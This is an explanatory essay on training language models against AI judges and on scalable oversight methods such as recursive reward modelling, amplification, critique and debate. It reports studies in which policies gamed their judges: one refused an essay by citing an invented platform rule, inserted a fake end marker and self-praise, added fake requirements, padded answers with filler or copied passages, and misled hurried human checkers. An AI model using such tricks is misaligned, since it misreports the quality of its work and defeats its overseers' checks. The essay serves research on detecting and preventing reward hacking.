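Developers now combine these forms. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which judges outputs against a rubric. For Kimi K3, the judge writes a rubric and then ranks candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one judge to check whether an answer addressed every part of a request and another to check each claim against the supplied documents.

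All of these judges can reward the wrong features. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* measured several biases in five models and found that style had the largest effect, mostly because the models preferred formatted text to plain prose. A policy trained on such scores can easily learn to add headings and bullet points. The order of the two answers hardly mattered. Three of the models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.

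### Early successes and limits

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) was an early demonstration that this procedure can train a model to outperform the people whose examples it learned from. People preferred Reddit post summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The people who wrote the posts also wrote the human summaries. They were not professional editors, and readers could judge a short summary fairly well.

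The gains depended on stopping training before the policy moved too far from its starting point. As it moved further, the reward model's scores kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this decline by using a large reward model in place of human opinion. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then trained policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score followed the curve

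R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, after which further optimisation makes the policy worse. Larger reward models allowed higher peaks. A penalty for drifting had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not buy a better policy for the same amount of drift.

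People can be misled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on the reading questions and 18.3 per cent on the programming ones. On the reading questions, the policy learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote code that passed the tests people tried but was harder to read. It learned to do this without being instructed to deceive anyone, because training rewarded answers that people accepted after a hurried check.

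### A policy that fooled the stronger judge

Liu and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with modern judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. These smaller judges supplied the rewards for three policies, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Judges that gave a score without reasoning all led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Increasing the training judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters only delayed the fall. Neither a penalty for drifting nor rubrics written by the reference judge prevented it.

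The reference judge's scores kept rising when training used the 4B and 8B reasoning judges. Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test would not have predicted this difference between judges with and without reasoning, because the 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8, slightly more than the 85.9 of the 4B judge with reasoning.

The researchers then read 100 outputs, and all of them used the same strategy. For example, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B was asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success. It refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to expose the strategy, but it kept working.

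It also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the policy's outputs with another model's on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The policy scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and just behind o3 at 92.4. A version trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on difficult prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. This version added fake requirements, which only its own answer met, to the user's request.

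A small policy had therefore found weaknesses in much stronger judges without training against them directly. One likely reason is that the training judges learned from the reference judge's reasoning traces and picked up some of its weaknesses. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without those traces, the policies still hacked the training judge but no longer scored well with the reference judge. So it is risky to rely only on a stronger model's scores as evidence that training has worked, especially if the training judge learned from that model.

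### More acceptance without more accuracy

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level mathematics problems, against frozen judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang could then use those answers to find errors the judges missed. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, the policy's average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it.

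| Policy and judge | Answers accepted, start to end | True accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, OLMo 1B judge | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 1.5B judge | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen 7B judge | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |

The accepted mistakes were often ordinary. For example, the 7B judge accepted a solution in which every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

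In a control run with rewards based on the correct answers, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so it had missed some real improvement when trained on the judges' scores. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, so its failure to improve may have had another cause, although it did collapse under the weakest judges.

Wang's results suggest that hacking depends more on the judge's own quality than on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's, the explanation many people expect. The 3B judge had a larger ability advantage over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet the 0.5B policy hacked its judge 3.5 times sooner. Better judges also ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. However, 12 pairings were too few to formally separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as their policies.

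The error rates help explain the different outcomes. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80 per cent of correct answers. For the 0.5B policy, the share of wrong answers scoring above that threshold rose from 16 to 47 per cent with the 7B judge, and from 45 to 99 per cent with the 1.5B judge. If both judges kept accepting 80 per cent of correct answers, J would fall from 0.64 to 0.33 with the 7B judge, weakening the signal, and from 0.35 to −0.19 with the 1.5B judge, reversing it.

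A similar failure can occur without a judge in the training loop. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Widely used judges score such answers for faithfulness, meaning whether the documents support them. Nagori rewarded the models using measures of word overlap that imitate these judges' criteria, and the models learned to copy passages. On medical research questions, accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to an average of 0.21 afterwards, counting only answers that the model stated itself. A faithfulness judge would still rate the copied passages highly, since a document always supports its own sentences.

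### Predicting the first exploit

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a policy will not find them all. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether developers can predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. They measured how often the starting policy produced each of 14 patterns, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", and how often the judge accepted that pattern as a correct answer. They called the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure.

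Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step. If a phrase appears in 2 per cent of them and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those, the phrase is rewarded about three times per step. A phrase that appears in 0.5 per cent of answers is rewarded only about 1.2 times per step, even if the judge accepts 95 per cent of the answers containing it. The first phrase should spread sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

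A policy exploited some pattern in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in only six. In six further runs with two competing patterns each, predictions of the pattern, recorded before training, were correct every time.

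The policy produced these patterns so rarely on its own that the researchers had to add them to its earlier training data. When they didn't, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. They also audited only for patterns they already knew, and subtle flaws in fluent arguments would be much harder to list in advance.

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. If one answer in a group of eight is rewarded, the update gives it a weight of about 2.5. If six are rewarded, each gets a weight of about 0.5. A trick that the judge accepts therefore has the most influence on problems that the policy rarely solves honestly. This is a drawback when training a model on problems at the limit of its ability.

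### What carries over to new questions

Training against a judge can teach a model something unintended even when the model does not hack the judge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

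One judge was set to accept only answers it rated almost certain to be correct. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. The judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, Llama refused 98 per cent of the questions about former-state capitals that it had answered correctly before, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day countries. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the questions it had refused.

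To confirm the cause, they changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With a grader about as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused to answer 5 per cent of unseen questions about capitals of former states when all 12 answers earned rewards, and 90 per cent when none did. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or refusal rates, because models trained with equally strict random rejections refused about as many questions in total. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

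The effect of correct verdicts carried over to new questions much less. Models trained with the answer key, or with the far stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as their judge, were not much better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model, which answered each question 32 times and abstained if its answers disagreed. Training with the judge's knowledge corrected about one extra answer in a hundred. The models had mainly learned to abstain when they were uncertain.

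Factual recall is an unfavourable test of whether training carries over to new questions, because knowing one capital does not help anyone work out another. The form of an answer carried over easily. When a grader rewarded length, the model also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A policy may therefore be able to learn from a judge how to organise a memo on any country, but it is unlikely to learn Peru's tariffs from a verdict on Brazil's.

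### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

Writing quality is largely a matter of form, so it should suit this kind of training if the judge has good taste. Researchers at Meta found that language-model judges often don't. They removed sections such as the abstract or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had models write replacements. The judges preferred the replacements to the originals in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). With a standard grading rubric, a judge scored the model's version higher every time.

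Meta's remedy, published in September 2026, is to build rubrics that make the judge favour the expert's version and then train a model on the resulting scores. Meta reported substantial gains, and its researcher Jason Weston announced that "we've solved the AI slop problem". According to Novaknown, the human evidence consists of 38 judgments, including 18 in which authors rated sections of their own papers.

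That is very little evidence for such a claim. If people had preferred the new model in 70 per cent of 38 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Authors may also recognise their own sentences and be unusually attached to them.

The method is also limited as a way to exceed human performance. A rubric chosen because it ranks experts first can train a policy to write more like experts, which would already be useful. But it offers no clear way to recognise a section that is better than the expert's, and might give it a lower score.

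### Warning signs without an answer key

Reading a sample of outputs is the simplest test, and it exposed the invented refusals that two strong judges had missed. It works less well when the mistakes are ordinary ones, such as a wrong sum, or when the reader lacks the expertise to notice them.

Developers can also count features of the output that should not change much. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), training on a reward for genuine legal citations raised that reward from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for the legal task barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The policy had learned to cite the same real statutes repeatedly, so the average number of citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46, an increase that a developer could have noticed without knowing any law.

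The reward formula itself may reveal a shortcut. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward whose main term was S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. If every claim is supported, a response with one claim scores 0.5 on this term and a response with nine scores 0.9, whether or not the claims are relevant. The policy took this shortcut by adding true but irrelevant filler.

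Sometimes a developer can work out the highest score an honest answer could earn. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) does this for answers that cite several sources. If all the sources repeat a single original report, a truthful answer should score at most 3 on the paper's seven-level scale. A higher score means the judge made a mistake or the policy has learned to present repetition as independent confirmation.

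Missing scores also matter. In Nagori's experiments, a standard faithfulness judge returned no score for 28 to 41 per cent of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for the untrained model. An average over only the scored answers would have hidden the problem. Another useful test is to reword the answers and score them again, since rewording should not affect the quality of the reasoning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43 per cent of a policy's gain in reward disappeared after rewording.

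A second judge can reveal that an apparent improvement depends on the choice of judge. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared two Claude models on 30 cases. One scored 0.10 higher when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, but 0.02 lower, well within the margin of error, when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. It also helps to keep a list, sorted by topic, of questions the model answered correctly before training and check whether it still gets them right, which would have exposed the lost capitals.

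### Remedies

Penalising a known trick often leads the policy to exploit a different one. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, and the policy exploited another. Nagori found that a penalty for bad formatting, a common defence against gaming, raised the rate of word-for-word copying from 0.27 with only the cleaning step to 0.99.

More precise rewards can do better. GRPO normally gives every word in an answer the same credit, so a copied sentence earns credit from the good ones around it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) instead scores each sentence separately and rewards only those that the model wrote itself. In the median setting, the trained model wrote 46 per cent more supported sentences of its own. Judges that compared whole answers rated it above models trained with other methods but only on a par with the untrained model, so by their ratings the method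 only prevented damage from training.

Combining judged rewards with checkable ones has produced clearer gains. In *GRACE* (2026), a 1.7B model trained only on its task score improved at the task, but one judge's rating of how faithfully its reasoning followed the source text fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both faithfulness and task results. The checkable reward presumably kept the model from raising its faithfulness score at the expense of the answer.

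Developers can also repair a model after training it against a judge. Training an Indian-language model this way had weakened some of its other abilities. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report that distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, recovered 81 per cent of what had been lost and kept most of the gains. This helps with abilities that developers can still measure, but it does not correct the judge.

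Other researchers try to give the judge better information. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that open files, run programs and search for evidence instead of relying only on the text they are given. Such a judge could look up the import duty on commercial ovens and find that the tariff the consultant cited no longer applies. It would still have to decide whether forty correct facts justify entering Brazil.

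## Recursive reward modelling and other ways to divide a judgement

Methods that help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model are called *scalable oversight*. One family of these methods divides an evaluation into smaller questions, has models answer them, and leaves a person to reach a verdict from the answers.

### Training the assistants first

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing this repeatedly, which it called *recursive reward modelling*. Developers first use ordinary RLHF to train a model, A₁, on tasks that people can judge unaided, such as summarising a document. People then use A₁'s help to judge outputs they could not have judged alone, and a reward model fitted to those judgements is used to train a second model, A₂. Next, A₂ helps people judge the outputs of A₃, and so on. The help may be background information,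 a summary of a large dataset, or the answer to a sub-problem that the person has chosen.

One proposed use of recursive reward modelling is training a model to write fantasy novels. People would take far too long to read and score enough novels. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar, and a person could judge each novel from these reports. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can judge whether an assistant does them well. With each round, the person relies on the assistants for more of the evaluation.

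Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating an output is easier than producing it. This assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" means answering the question again. Leike and colleagues reply that a person can ask for an explanation and check that instead. The procedure also assumes that the parts of an evaluation are easier to judge than the whole, and that a person can combine the answers into a sound verdict.

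The division also has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the oven maker could get its ovens repaired in Brazil, training does nothing to stop the policy from getting that part of the memo wrong. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose what to check and another look for omissions.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues proposed a closely related method, *iterated amplification*, in the same year. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into sub-questions, sending each to a copy of the current model, and combining the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so it learns only what the person can answer without help. As it improves, its copies become more useful, and the person can use them to answer harder questions, which supply the next training examples.

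In amplification, the assisted person writes an answer for the model to imitate, whereas in recursive reward modelling they score the model's own answers. A model trained on these scores can surpass that person, but it can also learn reward hacking.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks. One used a permutation, a rule for rearranging 64 items. The question was where an item ends up after, say, 12 applications of the rule. The procedure splits this into two questions, first where the item is after six applications, then where six more would take it from there. The other tasks were finding the shortest path through a network, evaluating a chain of variable definitions, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, and finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

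The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, though it received no correct answers to the full questions. Training took about twice as much computation per question. The model's training used the splitting procedure between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples.

These tasks were favourable because a hand-written program divided them in place of a person, and the simplest questions, such as where the rule sends an item in one step, always received correct answers. The experiment shows that a training signal can build up from reliable parts when somebody knows how to divide the task. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no evidence on whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

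### One memo as a tree

To show how such a division might look, Christiano and colleagues sketch a comparison of two transit systems, with branches for usefulness, cost and risk. An evaluation of the oven maker's memo could begin like this:

- Is the recommendation to enter Brazil sound?
  - Is there enough demand?
    - How many ovens do bakeries buy each year?
      - How many bakeries are there?
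      - How long does an oven last?
  - What would it cost to import, certify and repair the ovens?
  - What do local competitors charge?
  - What could go wrong?

The assistants start at the bottom of the tree. Suppose they report that there are 60,000 bakeries with one oven each, and that an oven lasts twelve years. Bakeries would then buy about 5,000 ovens a year. If the memo says 15,000, the consultant can mark the memo down, although she might not have questioned that figure on her own. She works up the tree in the same way until she has to weigh demand against cost, competition and risk, which she can't do by arithmetic alone.

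A tree that splits every question into four at each of three levels ends in 64 questions. If each answer is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 64 are right is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, each answer would have to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

Some mistakes hardly affect the verdict, such as an error of a few months in an oven's life. If three assistants answer each question independently and the majority answer is used, the chance that all 64 answers are right rises to 98 per cent. But voting doesn't correct a mistake that all three share, as when three copies of a model all treat the repealed tariff as still in force. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from one round of training to the next. They suggest that groups of models, or models trained to look for mistakes, might limit these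 errors.

### Summarising a book from its parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried the approach on a task that takes people a long time to judge. They trained GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at once, to summarise books that averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then repeatedly summarised groups of summaries until it had one summary of the whole book.

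At each level, people chose the better of two candidate summaries by checking them against the text the model had received, either a passage of the book or a set of lower-level summaries. Their choices trained the policy through RLHF. The judges could read the model's earlier summaries instead of the whole book. Collecting training data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

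For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because they contained the errors from every level below.

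The division itself caused some of these errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The lower summaries can similarly omit a clue in a detective story before anyone knows that it matters. People who compare a summary only with the summaries beneath it cannot notice what those left out.

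Training at the higher levels brought no clear improvement. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first summary above them did about as well on whole books as one trained at every level. So the skill carried over to levels the model had not been trained on, but training on the judgements that relied most on the model's help added little.

### Critics and critics of critics

An assistant can also look for faults and leave the verdict to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without a set of criticisms written by a model. Those given the criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws in about the same time.

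People might have been accepting bad criticisms, so the researchers also had writers plant flaws in some of the summaries. Readers with help found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those without. The writers judged 71 per cent of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73 per cent of the unassisted readers'. This is good evidence that the help was useful, although assisted readers still missed most of the planted flaws, and the largest increase was in minor faults.

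The same model had written many of the summaries, so it could find fault with its own work. But it could also detect flaws that it failed to put into words, and a judge can only use the criticisms that a model states. The gap between detecting flaws and stating them showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. Saunders and colleagues measured how well people found flaws, and did not train a policy on the resulting judgements.

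If a person cannot assess an answer, a criticism of the answer may be easier to assess because it points to the disputed step. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether this can be repeated. In their first experiments, people answered multiple-choice questions. Others compared two answers and chose their own, others compared two of those critiques, and on two of the five tests a further group added a third level. The results for school mathematics were:

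| Stage | Accuracy of one person | Accuracy of a vote at equal total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66% | 86% |
| Critique | 83% | 88% |
| Critique of critiques | 91% | 91% |
| Third-level critique | 94% | 94% |

The rise from 66 to 94 per cent overstates the benefit, because a third-level critique takes about seven times as much human work as a single answer. A vote among separate answers that took the same amount of work reached 86 per cent, which is 8 points lower, or five of the 64 questions. On an English test, the third level beat the vote by 67 per cent to 57. On civil-service questions, critiques of critiques beat a vote of equal effort by only 2 points.

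The researchers then had people judge answers and critiques by two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and English tests. Although the models outperformed people on these tests, people who compared two of a model's answers were more accurate than the model's answers in all four combinations of test and model, by 2 to 7 points. But moving from the second to the third level of critique lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations. These differences were small, and the models were much weaker than current ones, so the useful number of levels remains uncertain.

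Models gained much less from criticising themselves. When Qwen2.5 14B received one right and one wrong answer, its critique was right 56 per cent of the time and its third-level critique 52 per cent. Choosing between the two answers at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. When both answers were wrong, the critique found the correct answer about 1 per cent of the time. Further levels of critique can do little if the first level does not contain the correct answer.

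Training can improve a critic considerably. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a verifier for giving mathematical proofs the same scores as experts did. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model supplied those ratings, so the rise is not independent evidence that the criticisms improved.

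In the last two rounds of training, the models replaced human labelling entirely. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and a proof received a low score only if enough of the criticisms were confirmed by a majority of further checks. The researchers used these labels to retrain the verifier, which supplied rewards for the policy that wrote the proofs.

That policy solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the highest human score was 90. Mathematicians, rather than the verifier, assessed the proofs. The results depended on a large search that started with 64 candidate proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. They also don't isolate the effect of checking the criticisms.

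Still, this is the clearest success for layered criticism in training. Proofs suit it unusually well because one confirmed gap can invalidate a proof, and experts agree on what counts as a gap. By contrast, a memo with a dozen real faults can still give the oven maker the right advice.

### Which judgements to divide

Dividing works well when the judgement is already a list of separate questions. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria. When it graded them all at once, its agreement with experts was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Splitting the list among separate calls raised this to 0.79. Giving the single call the same total budget made no difference. Splitting also helped Sonnet 4.6 reach 0.75, above the 0.68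 that the stronger Opus 4.6 reached with the undivided list.

Smaller groups were not always better, and in one comparison agreement was 0.86 with 32 criteria per call but 0.73 with one. Breaking a single criterion into smaller checks mostly did not help, and it made the judges less accurate on legal and clinical documents. These results support giving each assistant a manageable share of the memo's checklist rather than splitting each question as finely as possible.

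The best way to divide a judgement also varies between tasks that look alike. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether a reference supports an answer. On one dataset, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate than judging it piece by piece, mainly because of answers that were only partly supported. On another, judging piece by piece was at least as accurate for every model.

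A judge can also understand the parts of a question but combine them badly. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could label the evidence for a claim as conflicting but often picked a side instead. Some recognised the conflict when asked about it separately. Requiring the judges to set out the conflicting evidence before they decided corrected 42 to 55 per cent of these mistakes, depending on the model. In one comparison, it removed 17 cases of wrongly picking a side but introduced 11 cases of wrongly finding a conflict.

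### Inheriting the assistant's mistakes

Help from a model can make a person's errors more like the model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about matters such as factual accuracy, unsafe actions and deception by AI systems. In one condition, Gemini divided each question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

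Groups of three people voting were right 62.5 per cent of the time without help and 64.5 per cent with help. But on the questions Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The share of all questions on which people could correct Gemini fell from about 13 to 8 per cent.

The study was not designed to prove that the help caused this change, but a likely reason is that people had little left to work out. On one dataset, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the parts. For training, the lost corrections may matter more than the small overall gain. If the policy makes the same mistakes as Gemini, a judge who has come to accept those mistakes will reward the policy for repeating them.

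### Ten findings and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues argue that dividing an evaluation can leave its hardest steps unsolved. The evaluation they consider uses a large body of research, much of it done by AI systems, to estimate the probability that a new model is not covertly pursuing its own goals.

Some parts of this evaluation still need difficult judgement. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a specially constructed model reveals about the new one, and experts may disagree. The consultant faces a milder version of this problem when she decides how much weight to give a survey of forty bakeries. Existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part. Bowkis and colleagues accept that division remains useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment research.

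Correct judgements of the parts can still produce a badly wrong total if the evidence is correlated. Suppose ten findings are each twice as likely if a conclusion is true as if it is false. If the findings are independent, together they favour the conclusion by 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and somebody who started with even odds should be 99.9 per cent sure of it. If all ten rest on one assumption and add nothing beyond it, together they favour the conclusion by only 2 to 1, and that person should be 67 per cent sure.

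Between these extremes, a shared assumption limits how much confidence further findings can add. Suppose a judge starts at even odds on a conclusion, and the findings favour it by 1,024 to 1 if the assumption holds but provide no evidence if it fails. If she remains 90 per cent sure of the assumption, her confidence in the conclusion should be 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 95 per cent. A hundred more findings that depend on the same assumption would barely change this figure.

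Bowkis and colleagues expect such links to be common. Copies of one model share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods. A group of findings can be linked even if no two of them are, so comparing them in pairs may not reveal the problem. Dividing the judgement can make the problem even harder to notice, because an assistant that checks only one finding doesn't see that nine others depend on the same assumption.

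The best reply comes from Christiano and colleagues, who point out that the parts only need to help "at all". If ten copies of a model working together do 10 per cent better than one, the model can still learn from their joint answer. Training also requires less of a judge than a safety assessment does, because it needs only a ranking of outputs, and a judge who is equally overconfident about every memo will still rank them correctly.

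This answers much of the worry about parts that remain hard to judge, provided the help improves the verdict. It is a weaker answer to the worry about correlated evidence, because the policy can learn which memos benefit most from the judge's overconfidence. If each finding carries odds of 2 to 1, three independent findings are together worth 8 to 1, while ten that repeat one assumption are still worth only 2 to 1. A judge who multiplies the odds will score the ten higher, so training would favour repetition. The average can also hide the damage, as when people assisted by Gemini did slightly better overall but corrected fewer of its mistakes.

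A judge who knows about a shared assumption can give it its own branch and count it once. For larger bodies of evidence, Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also suggest having a model condense a body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well another model can use them to predict the original conclusions. People could check those few studies more carefully. A dependence that nobody has noticed would still be missing from the network and might carry over into the condensed studies, which is one reason to train critics that are rewarded for defeating an argument.

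## How debate between models works and what its theory guarantees

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to compete at finding faults in each other's arguments before a human judge, whose verdict decides which model is rewarded. The models narrow their disagreement until the judge has to settle only one question, whereas a person who evaluates a memo with the help of assistants has to combine the answers to dozens.

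### The game

The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, can be copies of the same model. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Human verdicts are expensive, so a reward model fitted to them can judge most of the training debates. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

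Suppose the question is whether the oven maker should enter Brazil. Alice says yes. Bob says no, because a tariff would make the company's ovens more expensive than local ones. A judge who stopped here might side with Bob. Alice replies that Brazil has repealed the tariff, and quotes the repeal law. Unless Bob has an answer, Alice wins, and the judge has to read only one law. Irving and colleagues would therefore end a debate when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

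Some of the rules would seem harsh in a debate between people. Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's statements to win, and Alice loses if she abandons her answer for a better one. These rules keep debates short because a debater can't switch to a new argument whenever an old one fails. Neither debater has to defend a false answer, though, because both may give the same answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep every statement consistent with whatever the judge can check, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one contradiction. If so, honest answers win more often and training favours them. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. They find Go encouraging because a novice who cannot tell whether a champion's move was good can still count the score after two equally strong players finish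 the game from that position.

Debate needs extra rules when the evidence is weak. If Alice's case combines many uncertain points, she can state how confident she is in each, and Bob can attack a weak point only if she overstated her confidence in it. The judge should also reward a debater who shows that nobody can settle the question within the time allowed. But if the judge accepts that claim too readily, every debate will end that way.

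### From 1,024 steps to one

Suppose Alice presents the result of a 1,024-step calculation, and she made a mistake at step 700 that carried through to the end. The judge doesn't have time to check every step, so Alice states the value halfway through, Bob chooses the half he thinks contains the mistake, and they repeat this on the chosen half.

| Round | Alice gives the value after step | Is it right? | Bob chooses steps |
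|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

The judge now checks step 700 and finds the mistake. Alice could not have escaped by lying about a midpoint, because Bob always chooses a stretch that starts from a correct value and ends at a wrong one. Whatever value Alice gives for the middle, one of the two halves still has that property. When the stretch is a single step, that step must be wrong. If Alice's whole calculation is correct, no such stretch exists, and any step Bob leads the judge to will pass the check.

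Each extra round doubles the length of calculation a debate can handle, so a calculation of a million steps takes about twenty rounds. The judge's single check is good evidence about all the other steps only if Bob can tell which values are wrong.

### What ideal play can settle

Computer scientists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a proof that a polynomial-time procedure can check. An example is whether a very large sudoku has a solution, since a correctly filled-in grid proves that it does. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force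 a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it contains much more.

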